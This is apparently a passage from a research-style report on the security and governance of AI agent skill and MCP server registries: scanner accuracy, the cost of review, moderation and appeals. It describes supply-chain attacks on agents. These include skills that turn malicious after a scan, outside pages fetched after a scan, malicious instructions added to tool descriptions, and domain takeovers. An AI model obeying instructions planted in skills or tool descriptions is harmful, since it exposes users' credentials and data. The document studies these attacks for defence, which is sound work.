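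ClawHub stores and distributes its own copy of each skill, whereas skills.sh points to files in the publisher's GitHub repository.

### Most skills have no public feedback

Xiong and Zhang studied snapshots of ClawHub from 20 March, 22 June and 14 July 2026. Only part of the March data survived, so they reconstructed the rest from creation dates and a public archive. The registry had 33,399 listings in March, 65,175 in June and 68,096 in July.

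In June, 77.86% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had a comment. Yet the median listing had 515 downloads. Some downloads probably came from automated systems, but many people evidently install skills without leaving any feedback. A star also doesn't prove that anyone read the files. Xiong and Zhang didn't count private reports to moderators, so users may do more monitoring than these figures show.

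They also searched the 64,324 skills whose text they could read for signs of privileged actions, such as running commands, using the network or reading credentials. They found at least one sign in 85.06% of them, with about 58% showing signs of running commands and 57% of using the network. Because the search matched patterns in the text, sometimes just a web address, it measured what skills mention rather than what they do. Skills with comments had slightly more of these signs on average than skills with no feedback, so users aren't neglecting the more powerful skills in particular.

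An operator with little user feedback might look at other public data instead. Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven features, including downloads, stars and the number of files, predicted which skills would still be on ClawHub in July. None did so consistently. In the full June snapshot, skills with more downloads were more likely to remain, but among skills created by 20 March, those with more downloads were less likely to remain. Staying listed is a poor measure of safety anyway, since 97.54% of the June listings were still up in July.

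Two public sources of data disappeared during the study. The GitHub archive of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible between March and June. Closing it may have protected users, because in February it still contained malware that ClawHub had removed, but outsiders lost an easy way to compare old versions with new ones. ClawHub also stopped showing the text of comments and kept only the count, so a visitor in June could see that someone had commented on a skill but not whether the comment was a warning.

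### How much work human review would take

Between March and June, ClawHub gained about 349 listings a day after removals. At ten minutes each, reviewing that many would take

349 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 58 hours a day,

or about ten people working 40-hour weeks. Growth slowed to about 133 listings a day between the June and July snapshots, which would still take 22 hours.

These figures leave out updates, which can turn a safe skill into a dangerous one. Mitchell (2026) reports in *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks* that ClawHub scans thousands of published items a day. Reviewing even 2,000 by hand, at ten minutes each, would take 333 hours.

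Ten minutes is a plausible average for checking an alarm by hand. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, looked for accidental security flaws on ClawHub and checked 3,428 alarms by hand. All their labelling took about two person-months, or less than six minutes an alarm. Some types of alarm were much more reliable than others. Alarms about a certain kind of risky installation command were correct 95.0% of the time, but alarms that a skill would reveal a password or key in its output were correct only 5.1% of the time, because that depends on what the program actually prints.

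Automated scanning is far cheaper than human review. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which one SkillSpector scan using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cost about 16 cents. At that rate, scanning 349 new listings a day would cost about $57 daily, and scanning all 65,175 listings in the June snapshot would cost about $10,600.

### Why the scanners disagree

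Three scanners each gave a usable result for 61,990 of the June listings. They disagreed on 23,702 of these (38%), with at least one scanner flagging the skill and at least one not flagging it. Only 446 skills were flagged by all three. Another 15,874 were flagged only by a language-model scanner.

Employees of OpenClaw and NVIDIA found a similar pattern in *ClawHub Security Signals*, which covers 67,453 skills as they stood on 31 May. A single scanner accounted for 81.9% of the skills that any of them flagged. Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things:

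| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by fixed rules | Flagged by SkillSpector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% |

VirusTotal mainly detects harmful files, while SkillSpector mainly flags skills with too much power or no explanation of what they do. A language model produced the verdicts in the table, and no person checked them for this dataset. The table can therefore show how the scanners differ but not which is right.

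A majority vote would discard much of this information. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan classified as malicious, 50 had no flag from any of the three scanners. The other 156 had 190 flags in total, so at most 34 had two or more. Requiring flags from two scanners would have caught no more than 17% of the 206.

Scanners on skills.sh overlap just as little. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, ran two scanners of their own on skills.sh and compared the results with those of the registry's three. Of the 27,111 skills all five examined, at least one flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33. The share of skills that fail depends heavily on the scanner. On skills.sh, Socket failed 3.8% of the skills it examined, while OpenClaw's own scanner failed 41.9% on ClawHub.

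### How the scanners compare with human reviewers

To find out which scanners were right, Xiong and Zhang needed people to judge the same files the scanners had checked. They had complete files only in their copy of the GitHub archive, which ended on 20 March. They kept a skill only if its latest version on ClawHub was the archived one and every file matched exactly. Of the 61,990 skills, 276 qualified. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of them, and none had flagged the other 154.

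Two reviewers with several years of experience in software security examined a sample of 180 skills, including 80 that a scanner had flagged. They worked separately and without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They concluded that 69 skills deserved a flag and 111 didn't. Xiong and Zhang used these judgements as the reference standard and weighted them to represent all 276 skills.

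| Scanner | Share of problem skills it flagged (sensitivity) | Share of other skills it cleared (specificity) | Share of its flags that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 81.28% | 67.40% |
| Fixed rules | 21.67% | 95.38% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 50.74% |

In this study, reviewers flagged a skill when they saw a definite concern that a person should look into, such as one about privacy or money. They didn't flag skills for powerful abilities alone, and a flag didn't imply that the publisher was dishonest. The scanners' flags are similarly broad. Across the registry, the language-model scanner had labeled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious. A sensitivity of 61% therefore doesn't mean that the scanner catches 61% of malware.

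The reviewers thought that roughly 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged deserved a closer look. This is the most worrying result for anyone who treats a clean scan as approval. But the pool contained only skills that nobody had updated since March, and two other reviewers might have judged them differently.

Yang and colleagues tested scanners on malice itself. In November 2026 they reported that SkillSpector had advised users not to install up to 45.8% of the ClawHub skills for which they had its results. They then ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, most of which researchers had written for testing. Some of the results were:

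| Scanner and language model | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's fixed rules, no model | 7.4% | 0% |
| SkillSpector with Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| A.I.G. with GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |

Skill-vetter, which had the best overall balance, is a free community tool that none of the registries in the study used. Yang and colleagues tested each scanner separately, so the table doesn't show how accurate ClawScan's combined verdict is.

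The most common cause of false alarms was the handling of passwords and similar data. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued it, which is how such services normally check who is making a request. When scanners with language models missed a malicious skill, they had usually found the harmful part but dismissed it or underrated its severity.

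The scanners' verdicts can also change between runs. Yang and colleagues scanned the same skills three times with SkillSpector and A.I.G., both using Qwen3.6. In one real-world collection, SkillSpector gave inconsistent verdicts on 57.4% of the skills and A.I.G. on 64.3%. An honest publisher's unchanged skill can therefore pass one scan and fail the next.

### Why rare malware means many false alarms

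As on npm, a scanner raises many false alarms when malware is rare, and a less accurate one can be wrong nearly every time. The following sum is only an illustration. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 listings are malicious, or 1%, and that a scanner has a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 81%, close to those of the language model in Xiong and Zhang's test. It catches 61 of the 100 malicious skills and wrongly flags 19% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 1,881. The share of its alarms that are right is

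61 ÷ (61 + 1,881) ≈ 3%.

In Xiong and Zhang's pool, by contrast, 67% of the language model's flags were right. The share was much higher there because roughly 39% of the pool deserved a flag by the reviewers' broad standard. The model's accuracy on malware may be higher or lower than 3%, since Xiong and Zhang tested it on a different question.

A larger study shows the same effect with real malware. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*MALSKILLS*, 2026) built a scanner that traces how a skill's instructions, code and settings work together. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills, 95% of the skills it flagged were malicious. They then ran it on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and human reviewers confirmed that 400 (65%) were malicious.

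Reviewers confirmed 230 of 252 alarms on ClawHub (91%) but only 25 of 97 on a registry called Skills Directory (26%). Confirmed malicious skills were about eight times as common in the ClawHub collection, which explains part of the difference. Nobody reviewed the skills the scanner passed, so 400 is a minimum.

Test sets can exaggerate false alarms too. Wang and colleagues' scanner wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless skills in the test. At that rate, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms across the seven registries, but it raised 220. The harmless skills in the test were popular, and popular skills may be more complex than average. When Vu and colleagues tested scanners for PyPI, popular Python packages also set off more alarms than random ones. To know a scanner's error rate, operators therefore have to measure it on their own registries.

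Checking a flagged skill against the rest of its repository clears many false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues used a language model to make this comparison for 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged on GitHub. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. Two researchers also inspected 18 of the flagged repositories and judged them all harmless. The method costs about one cent per skill, but a capable attacker could make an entire repository look legitimate. They therefore recommend using it to sort alarms, not to decide whether a skill is malicious.

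### Approval applies to the files someone checked

A scan describes a skill at one moment, so its result can quickly become outdated. In June 2026, the security company AIR published a fake skill to test the checks. According to The Hacker News (2026), the skill collected only the user's email address, and AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents. Every scanner that AIR tried had marked it safe. In *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, Constantin (2026) explains that the skill relied on an outside page whose content could change after the scan, so the scanners could not check what the page would later contain.

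The other case was a real attack, on skills.sh. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a set of skills cloned from a popular AI tool. They were harmless when they first appeared in the registry's records on 5 July. On 11 July, the publisher added instructions that led to the theft of passwords and keys. Zenity Labs came across the skills on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report.

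By then the skills had more than 1.7 million installs. That figure combines several skills and can count the same user more than once, so nobody knows how many people the attack affected. The skills had also been on the trending list for much of July. Since skills.sh hides flagged skills from its rankings, its checks evidently hadn't led it to flag these as malicious. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out that Zenity sells security for agents and used the case to promote a tool, though the removals support Zenity's account. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that people who had already installed the skills had to delete them themselves.

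The same attacker uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI in July. Outside reporters, including the volunteer Kamil Mankowski, caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious. The packages were easier to catch because they were malicious from the start and PyPI's reporters watch for new uploads. A skill registry also needs people who watch for changes to existing skills.

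Registries that only link to skills can also end up pointing to abandoned repositories whose names a stranger could claim. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on skills.sh and Skills Directory that pointed to seven such repositories on GitHub. They reserved the account names themselves and alerted both registries.

A registry can prevent much of this by storing the exact files it scanned and giving users only those. If the publisher changes anything, the new version should have no label until the registry has scanned it. ClawHub comes closer to this than skills.sh does. Stored copies don't help with outside pages, so an operator also needs rules on what a skill may fetch after installation.

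### Ordering the queue and publishing the errors

Even a scanner whose alarms are false 97% of the time can save reviewers time. In the illustration above, a reviewer who picks listings at random has to read 100 to find one malicious skill, which takes almost 17 hours at ten minutes each. If she reads only flagged listings, she has to read about 32, which takes just over five hours. But if the registry hid every flagged skill automatically, it would hide 1,881 harmless ones, far more than PyPI's administrators were willing to accept.

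An operator can also review popular skills first. On ClawHub, the most-downloaded 1% of listings, about 650 skills, accounted for 21% of all downloads in June. Reviewing each of them once would take roughly 110 hours. Publishers can inflate download counts, but that would only get their skills reviewed sooner.

Some alarms are reliable enough to act on at once. In Yang and colleagues' test, ClawHub's fixed rules caught few malicious skills but blocked no harmless ones. Antivirus matches help stop copies of known malware, but VirusTotal's single flags still need checking because Xiong and Zhang's reviewers judged about half of them wrong.

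Users can't tell from a label what kind of alarm triggered it or how often the scanner is wrong. OpenClaw has partly addressed this by releasing both the data behind *ClawHub Security Signals* and a free tool, *ClawScan* (2026), that anyone can use to compare scanners on several test collections. But a scanner can perform very differently on a live registry than on test collections, as Wang and colleagues' scanner did.

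It would be more useful for each operator to publish how many of its own alarms are correct and how many bad skills it misses. Reviewers already produce the first figure when they check alarms. For the second, they would have to read a random sample of skills that passed. A sample of 300 would take 50 hours to read. If the sample contained no malicious skills, the operator could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the skills that passed were malicious.

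Publishing these figures would give honest users a way to judge a "Pass", which they now lack. It might also help attackers, but several of the scanners are open source, so attackers can already test a skill against them in private. An operator would have to repeat the measurement whenever it changed a scanner's language model. In Yang and colleagues' test, switching SkillSpector from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4 raised the share of malicious skills it caught from 69% to 94% but also tripled the false alarms.

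## The MCP Registry: one shared catalogue with other registries above and below it

ClawHub stores the skills it lists, so it can scan them, but the MCP Registry stores only a short record for each MCP server. The record gives the server's name, a description of at most 100 characters and directions for finding it. Package registries such as npm hold the code. Other catalogues, called subregistries, copy the records and apply their own selection rules.

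The Model Context Protocol project launched the registry as a preview in September 2025. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked its growth from 3,510 servers at the end of April 2026 to 18,966 three months later. At the end of November 2026 the registry was still in preview, and its operators warned on its website that they might reset its data.

### From npm to a company's approved list

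| Layer | Examples | What it holds | What its operator decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package registry | npm, PyPI, Docker Hub | The server's code | Whether to hold or remove a package |
| Shared catalogue | The MCP Registry | Names, descriptions and locations | Who may use a name, and which listings to delete |
| Public subregistry | GitHub's catalogue, marketplaces | Copied records, often with ratings or scan results | Which servers to include and promote |
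| Private subregistry | A company's own list | Approved public servers and internal ones | What employees may install |

Suppose Alice has written a server that gives agents weather forecasts. She publishes it on npm under the name weather-mcp. She then writes a server.json file, which names the server io.github.alice/weather-server, points to the npm package and lists the settings the server needs. She runs one command to log in through GitHub and another to publish this record to the MCP Registry.

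Marketplaces are expected to copy new records from the MCP Registry about once an hour, and agent programs are not meant to read from it directly. Some subregistries are more selective about what they list. For example, GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells publishers who want to be listed in GitHub's catalogue to email the company's partnerships team.

Next, a company administrator adds Alice's server to a private catalogue. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) explains that the administrator can treat the catalogue as a list of recommendations or restrict employees to the servers in it.

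The company has approved a record, but an employee who installs the server gets the program from npm, so what runs can still change. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that in tests by the security company Corelight, servers pinned to one version still pulled in new dependencies. A company that wants to freeze what runs has to pin the dependencies too, or keep its own copies of the server and its dependencies.

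### What a verified name proves

A publisher who logs in through GitHub may use only names that begin with the prefix for her account, such as io.github.alice. To use names based on a domain, such as com.example for example.com, she creates a private key and a matching public key. She puts the public key in the domain's DNS settings, which only the people who manage the domain can edit, or in a file at a set address on its website. She then signs a login request with the private key, and the MCP Registry checks the signature against the public key.

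This stops a stranger from publishing under a company's domain. On ClawHub, by contrast, unrelated accounts held 23 plugins under OpenClaw's official names until June 2026.

The registry used to let any member of a GitHub organisation publish under the organisation's name or overwrite its existing listings. Now only owners can do either. As of November 2026, the ordinary login command couldn't read people's roles, so owners had to publish from GitHub's build system or create a personal access token. An attacker could steal that token, though it doesn't need access to any code.

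None of these checks shows that a publisher is honest. A thief can open a free GitHub account, publish malware under that account's name and pass them all. Bharti found that 71.8% of the registry's names are tied to a GitHub account, which a banned thief can easily replace.

Names can also change owners. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), by a researcher at OX Security, examined 15,465 listings in five MCP registries. The listings pointed to 5,095 different host names, of which 2.3% no longer worked. Six host names were on expired domains that anyone could buy for $4 to $12 a year. The buyer would receive requests from any agent still set up to use the old server. If the previous owner had used the domain for names in the MCP Registry, the buyer could also pass the domain check and publish new versions under those names. A company that had approved one of those servers would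 see the same name before and after the sale.

### What the maintainers remove

The MCP Registry's moderation policy covers illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. The maintainers leave up servers that are badly made, duplicate others, contain adult content or have security vulnerabilities. Under the policy, anyone using the data should "assume minimal-to-no moderation". Deletion is the only ordinary penalty, and it comes without a prior warning or temporary hold. A publisher who disagrees with a removal can appeal by opening a GitHub issue.

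The exception for vulnerabilities leaves a lot of risky software listed. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) collected 67,057 servers from several registries before the MCP Registry opened. According to Schipper's *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (2026), the study found 833 vulnerable servers and 18 with suspicious descriptions. Under the MCP Registry's policy, the maintainers could remove any of the 18 that proved malicious but would keep the 833 vulnerable servers listed.

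There are good reasons to leave quality judgements to subregistries. In its launch announcement, the Model Context Protocol project said that it did not want to detract from catalogues that companies and communities had already built, and that different users need different selections. A bank and a hobbyist, for example, can reasonably disagree about a server that deletes files. The maintainers also admit they have little capacity for moderation. Some of them work for companies that publish servers or run marketplaces, so any ranking they produced would look biased.

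The disadvantage is that subregistries have to repeat one another's work. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) counted 17 MCP marketplaces, from Tencent's with 1,088 entries to Baidu's MCP World with 45,340. Reviewing 18,966 servers at ten minutes each would take about 3,160 hours, or almost 54,000 hours if all 17 marketplaces did it. Sharing one review would save most of that time, but any mistake in it would reach every marketplace.

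### When a server turns out to be malicious

The MCP Registry's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises people to report a malicious server to the package registry first and then open an issue with the MCP Registry. That order makes sense because if npm removes the package, new installations fail wherever the user found the listing, while deleting the MCP Registry's record leaves the package on npm.

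A remote server, which runs on its owner's computers, has no package for npm to remove. The maintainers can delete the listing, but the server keeps running and agents already connected to it keep sending it data. Cutting it off is then up to the hosting company, or to each employer and user.

When the maintainers delete a listing, they change its status to "deleted" and normally leave the record readable. The MCP Registry recommends that subregistries keep the status up to date and suggests they "may prefer" to drop deleted servers, but it requires neither. Anyone can copy the records without an account, so the maintainers can't know who holds copies or warn them all. If a marketplace updates hourly and a company copies the marketplace weekly, a deletion can take just over seven days to reach employees, and it may never reach them if the marketplace or the company ignores the status.

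Nobody appears to have measured how long deletions take to pass between these layers, but there is evidence that data based on the registry can go out of date. Bharti compared a scanner's 18,543 verdicts with the registry and found that 747, or 4%, applied to descriptions that publishers had since changed. About half of those verdicts were already out of date when the scanner issued them, because it had read an old copy of the registry. The scanner was Bharti's own, and others may do better or worse.

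*Beyond Takedown* (2026) studied packages for the Go programming language, which programmers usually download through a shared cache. After malicious code disappeared from GitHub, the cache still served 1,577 of 1,586 infected versions (99.4%). Such a cache protects programmers from sudden withdrawals like left-pad's, but it also preserves malware. Skills have the same problem. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that copies of the malicious skills Zenity Labs reported remained on other sites after GitHub and Vercel removed the originals.

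Few listings leave the MCP Registry. Of the 19,099 servers Bharti saw over 89 days, only 133 were missing at the end. Most of the others that disappeared were back soon and unchanged, so technical faults probably caused their absence. The low figure could mean that the registry contains little malware or that people rarely find the malware it contains.

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 17,630 marketplace entries and judged only 49.1% valid. The rest included abandoned projects and placeholders. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), 76 of 179 remote servers (42.5%) accepted a connection within five seconds. But 150 of the 179 came from Smithery, a commercial registry, so the result is weak evidence about the MCP Registry itself. The MCP Registry's maintainers remove broken servers, but only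 after someone notices them, and publishers can't delete their own listings.

Deleting a listing also doesn't protect people who never consult a registry. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents install discontinued servers that appear in their training data, although these servers have serious flaws that nobody is fixing. Attackers can also reach users directly through GitHub. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) describes two supposed cryptocurrency tools that users downloaded there, which installed malware as soon as an agent started them. The attackers' wallets had taken in about $49,900 since February.

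### Whether each layer relies on the others

The MCP Registry leaves security scanning to the package registries below it and the subregistries above it, but both can let a server through unchecked. On 6 September 2026, Schipper's index listed 74,101 MCP servers, of which only 5,143 were on npm or PyPI. Most of the rest were code that users copy from a repository and run. The index covers far more than the MCP Registry, where the share of servers with packages may be higher. A remote server can also run different code from what its owner publishes, so even a careful review of the public files may miss what it does.

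Subregistries may treat a listing as stronger evidence than it is. In Schipper's index, 18,946 servers were marked as being in the official registry. Schipper treats the mark as someone else's report, since it doesn't show that anyone checked the server. He also found 1,944 servers that his own tool would have given a good grade without having read their source code. He now labels these "insufficient evidence" so that users can distinguish a server in which a scanner found no problems from one it never examined.

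Adding another layer can even make it more likely that nobody checks, a problem that game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that checking a server costs an operator 1, that malware which nobody checks for costs every operator 10, and that operators can't see what the others do. An operator is indifferent between checking and skipping when the chance that all the others skip is 1/10. If n operators all behave this way, the chance that nobody checks is

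0.1^(n/(n − 1)),

which is 1% with two operators, 3.2% with three and 4.6% with four. Each operator checks less often because there are more others to rely on. Real operators have different costs and may lose customers if they miss malware, so these percentages are only illustrative.

Operators would have less reason to guess if they could see which version another operator had checked, and when. The subregistry format can already record the date and result of a scan. But each subregistry adds this to its own copy, so the others see it only if they look there.

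### How well the layers fit Ostrom's idea

It makes sense to manage names in a shared registry, much as it made sense for the joint district above California's groundwater basins to refill the aquifers. If each marketplace decided for itself who owned com.example, the same name could lead to different publishers in different marketplaces. A bank's choice of servers is a local matter, which the MCP Registry leaves to the bank.

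Malware is a shared problem too, because one server can appear in every marketplace, but the MCP Registry has no reliable way to get its warnings to those marketplaces. Ostrom also wanted larger bodies to check how well smaller ones performed, whereas the MCP Registry's maintainers neither approve nor inspect subregistries. The registries work as a nested enterprise for names, but for security they are closer to independent catalogues that share a data source.

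### Who makes the decisions

A working group of the Model Context Protocol project runs the registry. The group's charter makes it responsible for the service, the record format, name checks and moderation tools, but doesn't allow it to rank servers or host their code. The group aims for 99.9% uptime, which allows about nine hours of outages a year, but the registry currently comes with no guarantee of uptime or data preservation.

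The maintainers named at launch came from PulseMCP, GitHub and Anthropic. PulseMCP and GitHub run their own catalogues. Their employees know what subregistries need, but may also have to judge complaints about servers their employers promote or compete with.

The Model Context Protocol project has written rules for who prevails in a dispute, which RubyGems lacked. Its core maintainers can overrule the registry's maintainers by majority vote, and its lead maintainers can veto a decision by either group. Under the rules, maintainers serve as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. Power is still concentrated in the two lead maintainers, who administer all the project's infrastructure and are the only people who can propose changes to the governance rules. A change then needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from the Linux Foundation's legal entity for such projects.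 Publishers and users can comment and join discussions, but they can't vote.

The project has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation since December 2025. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* describes the foundation as a fund within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded the Agentic AI Foundation, and DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists them among its eight top-tier members, along with Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. By October 2026, the foundation had 305 member organisations (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

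The donation left the protocol's governance unchanged, so a company can't overrule the maintainers simply by joining. But it can gain influence indirectly by employing maintainers and letting them spend working hours on the project, which a small publisher usually can't afford.

### The transfer of the Agent Skills standard

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic gave the Agent Skills standard to the same foundation. *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (Anthropic, 2026) says the gift includes the standard's name, logo, website domain and GitHub organisation. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain the standard as individuals. One of the two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra, is also a lead maintainer of the Model Context Protocol. A steering committee with members from several companies will guide the standard, according to the foundation's announcement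 (Jones, *Agent Skills*).

The transfer settles who controls the format of a skill, but ClawHub and skills.sh still set their own rules on publishing. The format matters for security because it determines, for example, whether a publisher can list tools for the agent to treat as already approved. Anthropic proposed that the new maintainers start with numbered versions of the standard, a formal process for changes, and security guidance for people who write and install skills. By then, publishers had listed a million skills on skills.sh, and users had installed them nearly 280 million times.

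Neither announcement proposes a shared registry for skills, so the same name can still belong to different publishers on ClawHub and skills.sh. Some companies have built private skill libraries without a shared registry. According to Jones, employees at the marketing company Brainlabs submit skills, and a person reviews each one before it reaches the company's agents.

### Discovery without a central catalogue

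The Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) specification sets out a looser federation. One of its three authors works for Google and another for Hugging Face, and the August 2026 version is still a proposal. Under the *ARD Specification*, publishers describe their skills, MCP servers and other tools on their own internet domains. Search services index these descriptions much as search engines index web pages. An agent queries one of these services when it needs a tool, so the descriptions don't have to fill the model's context.

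As in the MCP Registry, control of a domain ties a tool to its publisher. Search services can also consider how people use a tool or whether it complies with particular rules. No single operator can reset the data or take a name away from its owner, which would protect publishers from the kind of takeover that WP Engine suffered on WordPress.org. But nobody can delete a malicious tool for everyone. Each search service would have to find and drop it separately, and a thief banned by one service could still reach users of the others.

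## Skill directories run by companies

Anthropic and OpenAI each own both a catalogue and the agent that uses it, so they can remove a malicious tool for all their customers at once. Nobody could do this under the ARD proposal. Vercel owns skills.sh, but that catalogue serves agents from many companies. None of the three companies gives publishers or users a vote. Anthropic, for example, can change its directory terms at any time without notice. These catalogues are not commons by Garrido-Merchán's test.

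### What each company checks

Anthropic runs one directory for plugins and another for connectors, its term for remote MCP servers. A publisher who has written only a skill must put it inside a plugin to list it. OpenAI opened its directory to outside developers in December 2025 (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). OpenAI now calls the listings plugins, and they can contain skills, an MCP server or both.

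| | Anthropic plugins | Anthropic connectors | OpenAI plugins | skills.sh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may publish | Paying customers who can edit the plugin's GitHub repository | Paying customers | People and businesses whose identity OpenAI has verified | Anyone with a public GitHub repository |
| First check | Automatic scan, after which a reviewer normally publishes the plugin | Automatic scan, sometimes with human review | Automatic or human review | Automatic review, after the first install |
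| Later changes | Scan of every version | The developer can change tools without resubmitting | Automatic checks of tool descriptions, and a new review for changed skills | Automatic review when the files change |
| After a refusal | Fix the plugin or appeal once | Read the feedback in the portal or email Anthropic | Fix and resubmit, or appeal by email | No stated way to contest an audit |
| Who sees the results | The publisher | The publisher sees feedback, and users see a label | The publisher | Everyone |

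Connectors are the hardest to check because the developer can change the server after Anthropic has looked at it. Most carry the label "Community", which means they passed an automatic screening. For the "Verified" label, reviewers test each tool, but Anthropic warns on its *Connector verification* page that this "isn't a security audit". An earlier version of the page described these connectors as reviewed for quality and security. Unlike the MCP Registry, Anthropic doesn't ask publishers to prove that they control a domain.

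OpenAI partly guards against servers that change after approval. It stores the approved description of each tool and regularly compares it with what the server now offers. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, users can't reach a new tool until it passes automatic checks, and a changed description doesn't replace the old one until it passes too. This should stop a developer from adding a malicious instruction to a description that OpenAI has already approved. But the code behind the tool stays on the developer's server, so the developer could start copying users' data without changing the description.

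A skill joins Vercel's directory, skills.sh, when someone installs it with Vercel's client program, so the first user installs it before any review. Claude then reads the files and flags anything a user couldn't read and understand, such as disguised code. Vercel explains in *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* that the system repeats the review whenever the files change. Yet the skills Zenity Labs found in August had stayed up for three weeks after their publisher made them malicious, so the review either missed the change or didn't run.

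Three outside companies also audit the skills. Vercel promises in *About skills.sh* to exclude any skill that fails all three audits. Scanners on skills.sh rarely agree, so this rule probably excludes very few skills.

### What an owner can do that volunteers can't

A company that sells AI subscriptions can pay staff to review submissions, while PyPI and the MCP Registry are short of staff. By default, an Anthropic employee must publish each plugin version that passes the scan, and a reviewer reads any version that the scan holds back. Anthropic says it doesn't charge publishers a fee to list connectors.

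A directory's owner can also see data that outsiders can't. Within days of launching skills.sh, Vercel noticed people inflating their install counts. It built an AI agent that looks for signs of this, such as installs spread evenly around the clock even though real users sleep. A person confirms each finding before Vercel corrects the rankings.

Identity checks make banned accounts harder to replace. In the earlier example, a ban deterred the thief only if a new identity cost him more than about $556. A GitHub account costs far less, and a month on a paid Claude plan can too. A false identity good enough to pass OpenAI's verification might cost more, though a thief could instead take over a verified publisher's account.

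The owner's most useful power is control over copies that users already have. After the July attack on skills.sh, people had to delete the malicious skills themselves. Microsoft uninstalls a blocked extension for its VS Code editor from users' machines, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026). Anthropic says only that when a publisher delists a plugin, users stop getting updates and their copies "may be removed". OpenAI can withdraw any plugin from its services without notice, which should cut off a malicious server for every ChatGPT user at once.

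It is also clear who is in charge, unlike at RubyGems. But users can't count on the owner to pay for its mistakes. Anthropic's terms say it has no duty to monitor listings and require developers to cover its losses from claims over their software. The main pressure on Anthropic comes from customers who could take their business elsewhere.

### Competing with its own publishers

A company that runs a directory may compete with the people who publish there. In its *Plugin guidelines*, OpenAI asks for functions that its own products don't already have. If OpenAI adds a translation feature, a translation plugin may no longer qualify, even if it works better than OpenAI's feature. Plugins may sell physical goods but not subscriptions or other digital products. OpenAI also chooses which plugins appear on the directory's main pages, and publishers can't apply for a place.

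Anthropic's directory policy excludes software that moves money, carries advertising or generates images, audio or video with AI, apart from some design tools. The ban on moving money protects users from theft, so a restriction isn't necessarily a sign of self-interest. Anthropic has also promised not to recommend one connector over another, and it ranks them by use. But it chooses which connectors to consider for the Verified label and reserves some features, such as embedded websites, for those with the label.

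Vercel publishes its own skills on skills.sh and includes them in its public table of audits with everyone else's. Outside companies do the audits, so users don't have to rely on Vercel's own assessment.

These rules let the owners favour themselves, but the evidence here does not show that they have done so. The takeover at WordPress.org came after its owner fell out with a competitor. Both Anthropic and OpenAI reserve the right to remove a listing for any reason.

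### Refusals without reasons

OpenAI promises rejected publishers feedback on the checks they failed, but some say they never received it. On OpenAI's developer forum, _millie.on, in *App rejected after a month with no explanation*, asked where to find the reason for a rejection. In another thread, *App rejected no rejection email / reason*, a publisher had waited about three weeks and learned of the rejection only from the dashboard. OpenAI tells publishers to appeal by replying to the rejection email, so those who never received one can't appeal that way. Two threads are too few to show how common the problem is.

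Anthropic's procedure for plugins is clearer. If a plugin fails the security scan, the publisher may see a category such as "Sends data to an undisclosed destination". The category helps an honest publisher find the problem without revealing to an attacker exactly which line to disguise. Anyone who can edit the plugin may appeal each decision once. But a publisher who edits or resubmits a rejected plugin loses the right to appeal that rejection, so someone who quickly fixes a small fault can no longer argue that the decision was wrong.

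In both directories, as at npm and ClawHub, the operator that refused the listing also decides the appeal.
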